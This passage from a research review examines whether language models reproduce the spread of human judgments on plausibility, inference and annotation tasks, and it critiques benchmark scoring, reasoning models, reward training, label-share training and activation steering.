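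Raising the temperature makes a single model less consistent, so even a perfect match with the human spread would have been hard to interpret. Personas and pooling are better tests because they try to reproduce differences between people. Both fell short of the human spread, although the eight pooled models were probably more alike than eight strangers, since they were trained on much of the same text. A simulated survey based on a model's samples would understate how much people disagree, because the samples vary too little.

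### The missing middle ratings

The difference between people and model samples doesn't explain why models avoid the middle of the scale. People's ratings, pooled over all items, have a peak there, so a typical person who rated all 210 items would give middle ratings fairly often, even if their answer to each item never changed. A model that behaved like one such person would also give middle ratings fairly often, but each of the eight models rarely does.

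The comparison of medians is slightly weaker evidence for this, because a group's median can be 50 when half its members answer 30 and half answer 70. One person's steady rating may then also be far from the group's median. The pooled ratings avoid this problem because they show how often individuals choose the middle.

Differences in how people and models were prepared may explain part of the gap. Participants practiced on examples from the low, middle and high parts of the scale, and read that "some situations will favor more uncertain responses." The models' prompt included the verbal guide but neither the practice nor this hint. The question's wording seems to matter less, since people gave nearly the same ratings when Kamath and colleagues reworded the question to be more like the models' prompt.

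COPA is old enough that most models have probably seen it in training, along with the preferred answer to each puzzle. A model that had learned these answers might rate the preferred effect too high and the other too low. Kamath and colleagues don't think they are testing a task the models have already learned, but they concede that familiar sentences could affect the ratings.

The models' lack of middle ratings has been described as overconfidence. The models do make stronger judgments than people, but nobody has counted how often these effects follow in real life, so the human ratings could be the less accurate ones.

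The models' written reasoning contains some information about disagreement that the ratings leave out. Gemini 3 wrote more reasoning for items that divided people more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The correlation was weaker for the other models, ranging from 0.14 for GLM-4.6 to 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1. By comparison, people's response times correlated with their disagreement at 0.31. Kamath and colleagues also read 100 pieces of reasoning and found that 90 of them discussed alternative outcomes before giving a rating. For example, when Kimi K2 rated how likely it was that someone with a flat bicycle tire pumped air into it, its reasoning included the possibility that the person would replace the tube or take the bicycle to a shop.

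### Ambiguous words in short stories

Other researchers have tested models on a much larger set of ratings of how plausible a word's meaning is in a story. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) describes 633 story openings, each with a sentence that has two possible meanings. In one, Emma feels overwhelmed after a long week and decides on Saturday to do something about it. The story continues, "She took three shots that day." Crowdworkers rated how plausible it was that "shots" meant small drinks of liquor, on a scale from 1 (not possible) through 3 (one of several equally plausible meanings) to 5 (the only plausible meaning).

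Each opening has three versions, one with no ending and two with endings written to favor different meanings. Crowdworkers rated both meanings in each version, which makes six items per opening and 3,798 in total. At least five people rated each item, and nobody rated two versions of the same story.

Everyone gave the drinks in Emma's story a 3. ProbCOPA has no item with such close agreement on the middle of the scale. One reason may be that a 3 here means a tie between meanings, which people can recognize without estimating how likely anything is.

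People disagreed widely on many other items. *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Islam and Erana, 2026) reports that 17 to 18 percent of items received both a 1 and a 5. Rare meanings are one source of disagreement. When a story described hotel blankets as "pretty lousy", all the raters gave "very bad" a 5, but they gave "infested with lice" a 2 or a 3. Gehring and Roth suspect that people often don't think of a rare meaning unless the story supports it. Adding an ending did not significantly reduce disagreement, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski similarly found that more context doesn't reduce it.

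Models sometimes relied too heavily on a single word. In one story, a performer waits in front of a large audience for "his cue", and the story ends with him ready to play snooker. People rated the billiard-stick meaning of "cue" 2.8 on average, perhaps because the rest of the story is about a stage. GPT-4o rated it 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rated it 5.

The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 also avoided the middle of this scale, but unlike the models tested on ProbCOPA, it answered 2 or 4 nearly every time. It chose 3 in only 0.2 percent of cases. People also chose 3 least often, but they did so in 15 percent of their ratings.

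### Results of the competition

SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, used these stories for a task in January 2026. Each system had to predict how plausible people would find a meaning. The organizers scored the predictions by their rank correlation with people's mean ratings and by what they call accuracy within standard deviation. This second score is the share of predictions that differ from the mean by no more than the standard deviation of people's ratings or 1, whichever is larger.

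Islam and Erana, who placed fourth, averaged 18 predictions from six models with three prompts each. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) describes the ninth-place system, which used only GPT-4o and a prompt with rules for choosing a rating.

| System | Rank correlation | Within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.00 | 45 percent |
| Always 4 | – | 56 percent |
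| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.46 | 66 percent |
| GPT-5.2 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 76 percent |
| GPT-4o (Wu and colleagues, ninth place) | 0.73 | 79 percent |
| Islam and Erana (fourth place) | 0.83 | 88 percent |
| Best person in each group of raters | 0.83 | 89 percent |
| SRCB (first place) | 0.86 | 93 percent |

Most single large models scored near the middle of the table. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o, with 80 percent of predictions within tolerance.

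The winning team's system did better than the best person in each group, but this doesn't show that it understands the stories better than people do. One person's rating is a whole number and depends partly on that person's taste. An average of many predictions has neither limitation, so it can be closer to the group's mean than any member's rating is. Islam and Erana found that the average of their three weakest models' predictions did about as well on the development items as their best single model.

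Showing a model both meanings at once, instead of one at a time, also improved the average of the two scores for nine of ten models, though usually only slightly. People had seen one meaning at a time and had to think of the alternatives themselves.

### Why the tolerance favors divided items

The tolerance is meant to be fair to models, since the mean is a less meaningful target when people disagree. But it also makes the items people disagree on most the easiest to get right by luck. The ratings below are invented.

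| Ratings from five people | Mean | Tolerance | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 1.96 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A random whole number from 1 to 5 passes 40 percent of the time when everyone answers 5, but 80 percent of the time when two people answer 1 and the rest answer 5. In the second case, a prediction of 3 passes even though nobody chose it, while a prediction of 1 fails. The pass rate also depends on where the mean falls, because when everyone answers 5, half of the accepted range lies above the top of the scale.

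Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in prediction errors, which averaged 0.96 points for the 420 test items with a standard deviation of at least 1 and 0.77 for the other 510. The items that divided raters were therefore harder to predict, but a larger tolerance can hide this in the percentage of predictions that pass. They also found that GPT-5.2, given a simpler prompt, made its largest errors on items with mean ratings between 3.5 and 4.5. Its errors were smaller near the ends of the scale, as in ProbCOPA.

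Each system submits one number per item, so neither score measures whether a system can predict disagreement. The strong results in the competition are evidence that models can predict average ratings, but not that they are calibrated to human disagreement.

Sumanathilaka and colleagues came closer to modeling disagreement by training two small models to produce five ratings, as if from five people, and then combining them. They report that this consistently did worse than imitating one rater, and suggest that the models added variety even to items that people find easy. In the test results, the share of predictions within tolerance fell for both models, but Qwen's rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.37. These scores measure only the combined rating, so they don't show whether the five simulated ratings were spread like those of five people.

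### Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other

A study from August 2026 appears to contradict the ProbCOPA results. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, had language models write and check sets of four sentences for psychology experiments. The sentences in a set differ only in who performs the action:

| Who "is catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field" | Intended class | Mean human rating for the class, from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible) |
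|---|---|---|
| A goalie | clearly plausible | 1.21 |
| A referee | somewhat plausible | 1.89 |
| A hockey player | somewhat implausible | 2.58 |
| A ballerina | clearly implausible | 3.86 |

Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics classified the 120 sentences in 30 such sets. Baghel and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

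$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters choose the same class and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. If two raters use all four classes equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.53 means they agree on about 65 percent of sentences.

The average kappa was 0.529 between two students and 0.530 between a student and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. When near misses counted as partial agreement, the figures were 0.806 and 0.821. Baghel and colleagues conclude that the model can replace a human rater for this task.

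However, the model was given each sentence's intended class and told to produce the best arguments that the sentence belongs one class higher or lower. The students' ratings largely follow the intended order, so a rater who simply repeated the intended class might also agree with the students fairly well.

Even without this help, the result would be compatible with the narrow spread in ProbCOPA. Baghel and colleagues compare the model with one person at a time, while Kamath and colleagues compare its repeated ratings with those of a whole group. A model can do well in the first comparison even if it gives a sentence the same rating every time. Suppose 60 percent of people call a sentence somewhat plausible and 40 percent call it somewhat implausible. Two people picked at random agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers "somewhat plausible" agrees with a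 random person 60 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer matches a random person at least as often as another random person would, for the same reason that total variation distance from a single person's answer favors overconfidence. A model can miss the most common answer on some sentences and still do as well as a person.

The classes also hide the other difference that Kamath and colleagues found. No class covers middle ratings, so a model isn't penalized for avoiding them. Half of the sentences were written to be clearly plausible or clearly implausible, and the models tested on ProbCOPA also agreed with people on such items. The students disagreed most about the somewhat implausible sentences, and the best model classified only 57 percent of those correctly.

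## Experiments on reasoning and training

The eight models that avoided the middle of the scale in the ProbCOPA experiment were all reasoning models, so their training may be part of the cause. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as teaching it to follow instructions. Chain-of-thought reasoning is text a model writes to work through a question before answering it. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and coding, and is trained to make successful attempts more likely.

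### How a reward can narrow a distribution

Suppose 60 percent of people say that a premise supports a hypothesis, 30 percent say it leaves it open and 10 percent say it contradicts it. Developers give a model one point for the majority answer and nothing for the others. As in Wagner and Abend's coin example, the model does best by giving the majority answer every time, unless a penalty keeps it close to its starting distribution. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best probabilities are

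$$q_k\propto q_k^{\text{start}}\,e^{r_k/\beta}$$

where $r_k$ is the number of points for answer $k$. A model that started out matching people exactly would raise "supports" from 0.60 to 0.92 if $\beta$ were 0.5, and to above 0.999 if $\beta$ were 0.1.

Developers mostly apply such rewards to problems that have one right answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether the narrowing spreads to questions on which people disagree.

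Plenty of evidence shows that post-training makes a model's answers more alike. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reviews studies in which rewarding only the correctness of the final answer raised accuracy but reduced the variety of solutions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore the lost variety.

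*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models directly with people by measuring the probability each model assigns to people's responses in behavioral experiments. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted these responses better than its post-trained version. The average gap on the paper's measure was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.11 for instruction-tuned ones. Across successive generations of Qwen models, the base versions got better at predicting people, but the gap between them and the instruction-tuned versions grew. Narrower distributions may not fully explain the gap because, according to the paper, narrowing alone would leave a model's most probable answer unchanged, so the model should still predict people's choices at least as accurately as before.

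Post-training may also move some of the variety into individual answers. A table in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists an earlier finding that post-training makes separate answers more alike but puts more viewpoints into each one. If so, a model would look more certain when sampled repeatedly than when it describes in a single answer how people disagree.

### Sampling answers or asking for shares

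Ni and colleagues compared these two approaches in 60 setups, which combined five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting a distribution, and prompts with or without worked examples. Their five datasets cover human judgments other than plausibility. In one, people judged whether a post is hate speech; in three, whether it expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion; and in one, which chatbot answers are more helpful.

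In one approach, the model stated what share of annotators would choose a label. In the other, the researchers asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. On ordinary items, the stated shares were closer to the human shares in 92.5 percent of comparisons, and their variance correlated better with human variance in 95 percent. On items that divided people, the stated shares were closer in 98.3 percent.

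The comparison was lopsided, however, because the sampling prompt asked for the majority label and the other prompt asked for shares. A model that correctly estimates a 60 to 40 split should name the majority label all ten times, which would count as a prediction of 100 percent. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, and stated shares won only 28.3 percent of those comparisons. The result supports asking for shares when shares are wanted, but it doesn't show how well sampling would work if each answer stood for one annotator.

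### Reasoning models and divided annotators

To test the effect of reasoning, Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with chat models built from the same base models. The chat models answered either immediately or after a prompt to think step by step. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 random items and 200 items that divided annotators, with between a third and a half in the minority.

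On the divided items, the reasoning models came closer to human judgments than their counterparts in only 18 percent of comparisons. Step-by-step prompting brought the chat models closer to human judgments in 70 percent of comparisons on divided items and 72 percent on random ones. The table shows the average distance from the human share on divided items, for prompts without worked examples.

| | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
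|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

These averages are less one-sided than the 18 percent figure. The reasoning models always do worse than the chat models that think step by step, but usually by only a few percentage points. They beat the chat models' immediate answers on four of the five datasets, but with worked examples in the prompt, they do worse than the immediate answers on four of the five.

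A model can also do well on this test without any insight, because the divided items were chosen so that every human share lies between a third and two thirds. A rule that always predicted 50 percent would never be off by more than 17 percentage points, and every average in the table is worse than that. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human shares, had an average distance of only 0.09 on the divided chatbot items, about half that of the best large model. But on random chatbot items, the variance of its predictions had a correlation of 0.003 with the variance of people's answers, so it predicted a split without being able to tell which items split people.

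On random items, where people often agree, the reasoning models came slightly closer to the human shares, doing better in a statistically significant 62 percent of comparisons. This would be expected if their predictions were more extreme, because extreme predictions are more accurate when people agree and less accurate when they don't. The two groups of models did not differ significantly in how well they identified the divisive items. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning models predict too little disagreement than that they can't recognize where it occurs.

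It also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek trained only the largest of these reasoning models that way. The four smaller ones were trained to imitate text that the largest had generated, so they may have picked up its style of answering along with its reasoning.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model and its chat counterpart made different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them alike, while the chat model's output discussed people with different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages this focus on the objective part of a prompt. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a small sample chosen because the models disagreed.

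The researchers extended a model's reasoning by replacing the marker that ends it with the word "Wait", but this rarely improved the model's predictions significantly. Five worked examples improved predictions for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot preferences. Post-training may limit the effect of examples and other context. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that stronger post-training makes models harder to steer through the prompt, which might also explain why personas did so little to widen the spread of the likelihood ratings that Kamath and colleagues collected.

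### Before and after reasoning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how reasoning changes a single model's answers. They gave seven open reasoning models (20 to 70 billion parameters) the pairs and stories from ChaosNLI, each of which 100 people had judged. They turned each item into a multiple-choice question and recorded each model's scores for the answer letters before and after reasoning. The table averages the results over the seven models.

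| Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Divergence from people before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 64 percent | 65 percent | 0.085 | 0.078 |
| SNLI | 66 percent | 77 percent | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| αNLI | 82 percent | 88 percent | 0.102 | 0.087 |

The divergence fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. It often fell even when accuracy also fell, as happened with five of the seven models on the MNLI pairs.

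Developers train reasoning models to reason before they answer, so the answers these models give without reasoning are a weak starting point. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the MNLI pairs was 44 percent before reasoning and 67 percent after. Some of the improvement may just come from using the model as intended.

A more serious problem is how Chen and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities. A model's actual probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its raw scores, or logits. Chen and colleagues instead divided each answer's logit by the sum of the logits:

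$$p_j=\frac{s_j}{\sum_i s_i}$$

They reason that the exponential changes how spread out the scores are, and they want to preserve the model's relative preferences. But the logits in their experiments were typically above 10, and dividing such large numbers by their sum gives nearly equal shares. In the following invented example, people split 75, 20 and 5 percent on a pair.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
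|---|---|---|
| Logits | 20, 19, 18 | 30, 18, 16 |
| Logits divided by their sum | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.28, 0.25 |
| Total variation distance from people | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| The model's actual probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Total variation distance from people | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Reasoning brings the model closer to people when measured by the first method, but further from them when measured by its actual probabilities. The reported fall in divergence could therefore just mean that reasoning made the models more decisive, after the conversion had made their initial shares too even. Chen and colleagues repeated one analysis with exponentials, but they first divided the logits by 10, which also evens out the shares, and they didn't redo the comparison of results before and after reasoning. It is still unclear whether reasoning brings these models' actual answer probabilities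 closer to human shares.

### Swapping the reasoning text

Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written. With seven models and seven sources of text, this produced 49 results per dataset. They then split the variance of these results into a part that depends on which model reads the text, a part that depends on which model wrote it, and a remainder:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

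Here $y_{ij}$ is the result for model $i$ reading text from model $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the effects of the reader and the text, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. On the MNLI pairs, the text accounted for 99.5 percent of the variance in accuracy and the reader for 0.1 percent. For divergence from people, the reader accounted for 83.3 percent of the variance and the text for 8.7 percent. The reader also accounted for most of the variance in divergence on the other two datasets, at 68 and 77 percent.

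The result for accuracy is less surprising because the reasoning usually ends by naming an answer, as in "Thus choose A," which a model reading it only has to copy. Most of the text's influence on accuracy came from its end. When Chen and colleagues cut the text short, the first 70 percent explained 18 percent of the variance in accuracy, the first 80 percent explained 38 percent, and the first 90 percent explained 65 percent.

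Reasoning may still have a large effect on the distribution despite the result for divergence, because the analysis only compares one model's text with another's. Nearly every text reduced the divergence as Chen and colleagues measure it, and if all seven had helped equally, the text would explain none of the variance. The percentages also refer to small differences, since the models' divergences on the MNLI pairs ranged only from 0.072 to 0.083 when they read their own reasoning. Some of the variance attributed to the reader may also come from the conversion, because adding the same amount to all of a model's logits makes its shares more even without changing its actual probabilities.

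### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Ni and colleagues compare models that had different training and conclude that reasoning models are worse at predicting disagreement. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning brings a model closer to people, but they compare the model with itself. The findings could both be true if the training of reasoning models makes them predict too little disagreement and the reasoning then partly corrects this. Ni and colleagues also found that chat models improved when they thought step by step, which fits this explanation.

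The tasks and readouts also differ. People can disagree about hate speech because of their values, whereas disagreement about a premise and hypothesis often depends on the wording or on how strict a standard they apply. A stated share is a forecast about annotators, and the score for a letter is the model's own leaning towards an answer. Chen and colleagues measured this leaning after one particular piece of reasoning, but a model that reasons afresh each time gives answer $a$ with probability

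$$P(a)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(a\mid r)$$

where the sum runs over all the reasoning texts $r$ that it might write. If six texts in ten end in "supports" and four in "leaves open", the model gives these answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, although each text leaves it almost certain. A single reading would miss that variation. To settle the matter, researchers would have to collect stated shares and repeated answers from the same models on the same items, with and without reasoning.

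### Rewarding a match with people

The narrowing effect of a reward is easier to see when the reward concerns ambiguous items. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state a probability for each answer. They rewarded one version for putting a high probability on the most common human answer, and another for matching the share of people who chose each answer. The table gives the results on the SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

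| Training | Jensen–Shannon distance from people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.375 | 60 percent |
| Reward for the majority answer | 0.477 | 70 percent |
| Reward for matching the shares | 0.192 | 74 percent |
| The same, with more weight on divided pairs | 0.181 | 77 percent |

Rewarding the majority answer made the model more accurate but moved its distribution of answers further from people's, mainly on pairs with high disagreement. On those pairs, the overlap between the two distributions was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.84 for the untrained model. On pairs with low disagreement, the overlap was 0.97. On two datasets about emotions, however, where the untrained model was much further from people, rewarding the majority answer brought the model closer to them, and training it to match the share of people who chose each answer brought it closer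 still.

Given the formulas in the paper, the weighting in the last row should make almost no difference. The training method generates several answers to each item, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any weight applied equally to all the rewards for an item, so halving rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 has no effect. The only exceptions are items on which people are unanimous, which have zero weight and so drop out. The small gain is more likely due to dropping these items, or to chance, than to extra emphasis on pairs that people disagree about.

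The trained model still makes large errors on individual items. On one pair, 45 percent of people answered "supports", 17 percent "leaves open" and 38 percent "contradicts". The untrained model gave all of its probability to "contradicts". After training, it identified several valid readings but gave half of its probability to "leaves open", the answer the fewest people chose.

The human shares in ChaosNLI come from 100 labels per pair, and few other datasets have that many. The main experiments don't test whether a model that learned to match people on one task matches them better on another.

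### Training on shares and the number of labels

A simpler method than reinforcement learning for matching people is to train a model to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer, instead of the majority label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, questioned whether these shares are worth collecting. They compared training on the shares with label smoothing, which needs only one label per item. Label smoothing takes the same amount of probability from the majority answer on every item and spreads it over the other answers.

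The experiment started with BERT, a 2018 model, already trained on ordinary inference labels. The label shares came from about 36,000 pairs with five labels each. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's and people's label distributions on ChaosNLI.

| | SNLI part | MNLI part |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.244 | 0.343 |
| Further training on majority labels | 0.261 | 0.348 |
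| Best label smoothing | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| Training on shares | 0.192 | 0.276 |
| Best temperature scaling | 0.200 | 0.233 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model well calibrated to accuracy captures human disagreement without special data. But they chose their best temperatures, 2 and 4, using the ChaosNLI items themselves, which gives temperature scaling an unfair advantage. With temperatures chosen on other data, the distances were 0.227 and 0.290, so training on shares did better than temperature scaling on both parts. On the MNLI part, smoothing still did slightly better than training on shares.

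Kohli explains why such simple corrections can do well on average distance without showing which items are ambiguous. He trained a newer model, DeBERTa, on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs and compared five strengths of label smoothing with training on the shares of people who chose each label. On unseen pairs, the correlation between the model's entropy and people's entropy was 0.49 after training on majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 after training on shares. Smoothing treats every item as somewhat ambiguous, so the model doesn't learn which ones are. The strongest smoothing beat training on shares on the most divided third of the pairs, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.14 against 0.17, but did worse on the clearest third, with 0.27 against 0.12.

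The advantage doesn't come only from learning the habits of particular annotators. When Kohli trained on the labels of 80 people and tested against those of the other 20, the correlation was 0.58 with shares and at most 0.42 with smoothing.

He then repeated the training with fewer labels per pair. The percentages in the table are shares of the improvement that 100 labels bring over majority labels.

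| Labels per training pair | Improvement in divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 percent | 51 percent | 0.57 |
| 10 | 91 percent | 74 percent | 0.61 |
| 20 | 94 percent | 89 percent | 0.63 |
| 50 | 98 percent | 98 percent | 0.65 |

Even three labels per pair are useful for training, because the model can average out their noise over thousands of pairs. On unseen pairs, a model trained this way predicts disagreement better than a survey of three people would, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.44. A survey of ten people would do better than any of these models, with a correlation of 0.74.

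These figures somewhat understate how many labels the method needs, since Kohli always used 100 labels per pair to decide when to stop training. He found the same pattern when he trained a new model on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. This shows that the method works on another dataset, but not that a model trained on one dataset would work on another.

Wang and colleagues did test their models on new material, using pairs based on patients' medical histories. Training on shares from general material reduced the average logarithmic loss, a score for probabilities in which lower is better, from 1.12 to 0.96. Label smoothing reduced it to 0.87, and training on medical pairs alone reduced it to 0.57. The general shares therefore helped, but less than a modest amount of training on medical pairs did. Each medical pair has only one label, so the test doesn't show whether the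 models matched disagreement among doctors.

### Correcting the activations

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the model's weights unchanged and correct its activations while it is answering. Their correction differs from item to item:

$$h'(x)=h(x)+\alpha\,V\,a(x)$$

For item $x$, $h(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer, taken at the last token of the question. $V$ contains a few directions, usually eight, and $a(x)$ sets how far to move the activations along each. A linear formula computes $a(x)$ from the activations and the model's original scores for the answers, and $\alpha$ scales the whole correction. The remaining layers turn the corrected activations into answer probabilities. During training, Lyu and colleagues adjust the directions and the formula so that these probabilities match human ratings. After training, the method needs no ratings for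 new items.

The tests of steering covered 14 benchmarks, most of which ask people to rate summaries or chatbot answers. ChaosNLI is the only one on natural language inference. The main comparisons use a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The alternatives included temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration and fine-tuning on human ratings. Dirichlet calibration rescales the output separately for each answer, so it can correct a general preference for one of them. Fine-tuning trained only small added modules, with about 10 million parameters in total, compared with at most 115,000 for steering.

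| | Distance on ChaosNLI | Average distance on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.371 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.220 | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.214 | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.198 | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.184 | 0.338 |

Steering beat every form of output rescaling on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, and fine-tuning did a little better still. On ChaosNLI, though, rescaling with a single temperature achieved 87 percent of steering's improvement. A model that predicted the population's shares exactly would have a Jensen–Shannon distance of only about 0.04 from 100 people's labels, and all of these methods remain clearly above that. The average over the 14 benchmarks is harder to interpret because several of them have just three ratings per item and therefore a high noise floor.

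Lyu and colleagues also computed corrections from the human ratings of the same items they were testing. These reduced the average distance to 0.179, so changing one layer is enough to produce distributions much closer to people's. This result doesn't show that the original activations contain the information needed to predict those distributions, because the corrections already used the human ratings.

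For ChaosNLI, the method learned from 17,986 other inference pairs with five labels each, or about 90,000 labels, and used another 6,015 pairs to choose its settings. Less training data can still bring some gain. With 100 training items, steering did better than Dirichlet calibration at predicting ratings of how coherent summaries are, and slightly worse on two other benchmarks. With 1,000 items on one of those two, steering did better than calibration, but fine-tuning did best. All of these tests still used the full set of additional items to choose settings, so they needed more ratings than the training items alone provided.

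The corrections work poorly on new tasks. Lyu and colleagues trained them on one of seven benchmarks with five-point ratings and applied them to the other six. The table shows the average error against individual ratings, measured with a proper scoring rule where lower is better.

| | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 1.10 | 1.10 |
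| Dirichlet calibration | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.79 |

On a new benchmark, steering kept about two fifths of its improvement and Dirichlet calibration kept three fifths. The simplest of the three methods performed worst on the benchmark it was fitted to but best on others, perhaps because much of what transfers is a general correction for overconfidence. All seven benchmarks concern the quality of summaries or chatbot answers, so the test doesn't cover transfer to or from judgments of plausibility.

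## Whether a model's uncertainty means the same as human disagreement

Training can bring a model's probabilities closer to the shares of people who give each answer, but whether that makes the probabilities better depends on what they are used for. For the statement about staying awake for five days, a probability of 0.53 is useful for predicting the results of another survey but not for learning what the human body can do.

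### Two readings of the same number

Some researchers think that when no single answer is correct, a model's probabilities should match the share of people who give each answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of a request that one person finds polite and another neutral. According to the paper, such differences are real, so a model that is certain about an ambiguous case misrepresents it. Tao and colleagues explain that comparing a model's probabilities with these shares shows how overconfident the model will seem to a user who hears the answer of one person picked at random.

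The opposing view is that a probability should express the model's own uncertainty about its answer or about the event. A well-informed model may then be certain about a question on which the public disagrees, such as whether the Earth is flat (Wagner and Abend's example).

People may disagree about a plausibility item because they don't know the answer or because its wording is vague. The five-day statement probably has a correct answer that many people don't know, but nothing settles whether a venue that squeezes in 40,000 people holds "many".

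Researchers don't always make clear which view they take. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that common explanations of calibration fit both views. One is that an event with a probability of 70 percent should occur 70 percent of the time. The "event" could be that the model's answer is correct, or that a person gives that answer.

A model may spread its probability evenly over "supports", "leaves open" and "contradicts" because it has learned that people split three ways on such items, or because it cannot predict the answer. The output is the same in both cases, but a user should trust it only in the first.

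Baan and colleagues therefore want two separate outputs. The answer probabilities should represent the share of people who would choose each answer, and another output should estimate whether the model is wrong, such as the output of a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. One reason is that ordinary training fits a single rule for turning inputs into probabilities and doesn't teach the model to represent uncertainty about that rule. They wrote about classifiers, which produce only one set of probabilities per item. With a chat model, a tester can also ask two separate questions, how people would answer and how likely the event is.

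Later experiments support distinguishing uncertainty that comes from ambiguity from uncertainty that signals a likely error. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable, so a model that is uncertain between them isn't about to make a mistake. In the paper's experiments, six measures of uncertainty predicted errors better on questions with one answer than on questions with several. Telling the error predictor which questions were ambiguous improved its predictions.

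The same measures detected ambiguity poorly. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an ambiguous question scored as more uncertain than an unambiguous one only 54 or 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. A classifier fitted to the model's activations reached 71 to 73 percent on that dataset, but did little or no better than the uncertainty measures on two others. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that ambiguity can even lower measured uncertainty, because a model may answer confidently based on one reading. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that people would agree.

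*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports that individual crowd workers can recognize ambiguous inference items, so disagreement is not the only sign of ambiguity. For such items, a description of the possible readings may be more useful than any probability.

### Everyone unsure, or two confident camps

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that traffic was bad after an accident. In one group, everyone says 50 percent. In another, half say 0 and half say 100. Now make them answer yes or no, and assume that each person says "yes" with a probability equal to their estimate, $p_i$. If $\bar p$ is the average estimate, the variance of the answers, like that of ratings, is the sum of a part within each person and a part between people:

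$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)+\text{variance of }p_i$$

| | Everyone says 50 | Half say 0, half say 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Expected share of "yes" answers | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Doubt within each person | 0.25 | 0 |
| Difference between people | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 50 percent | 100 percent |

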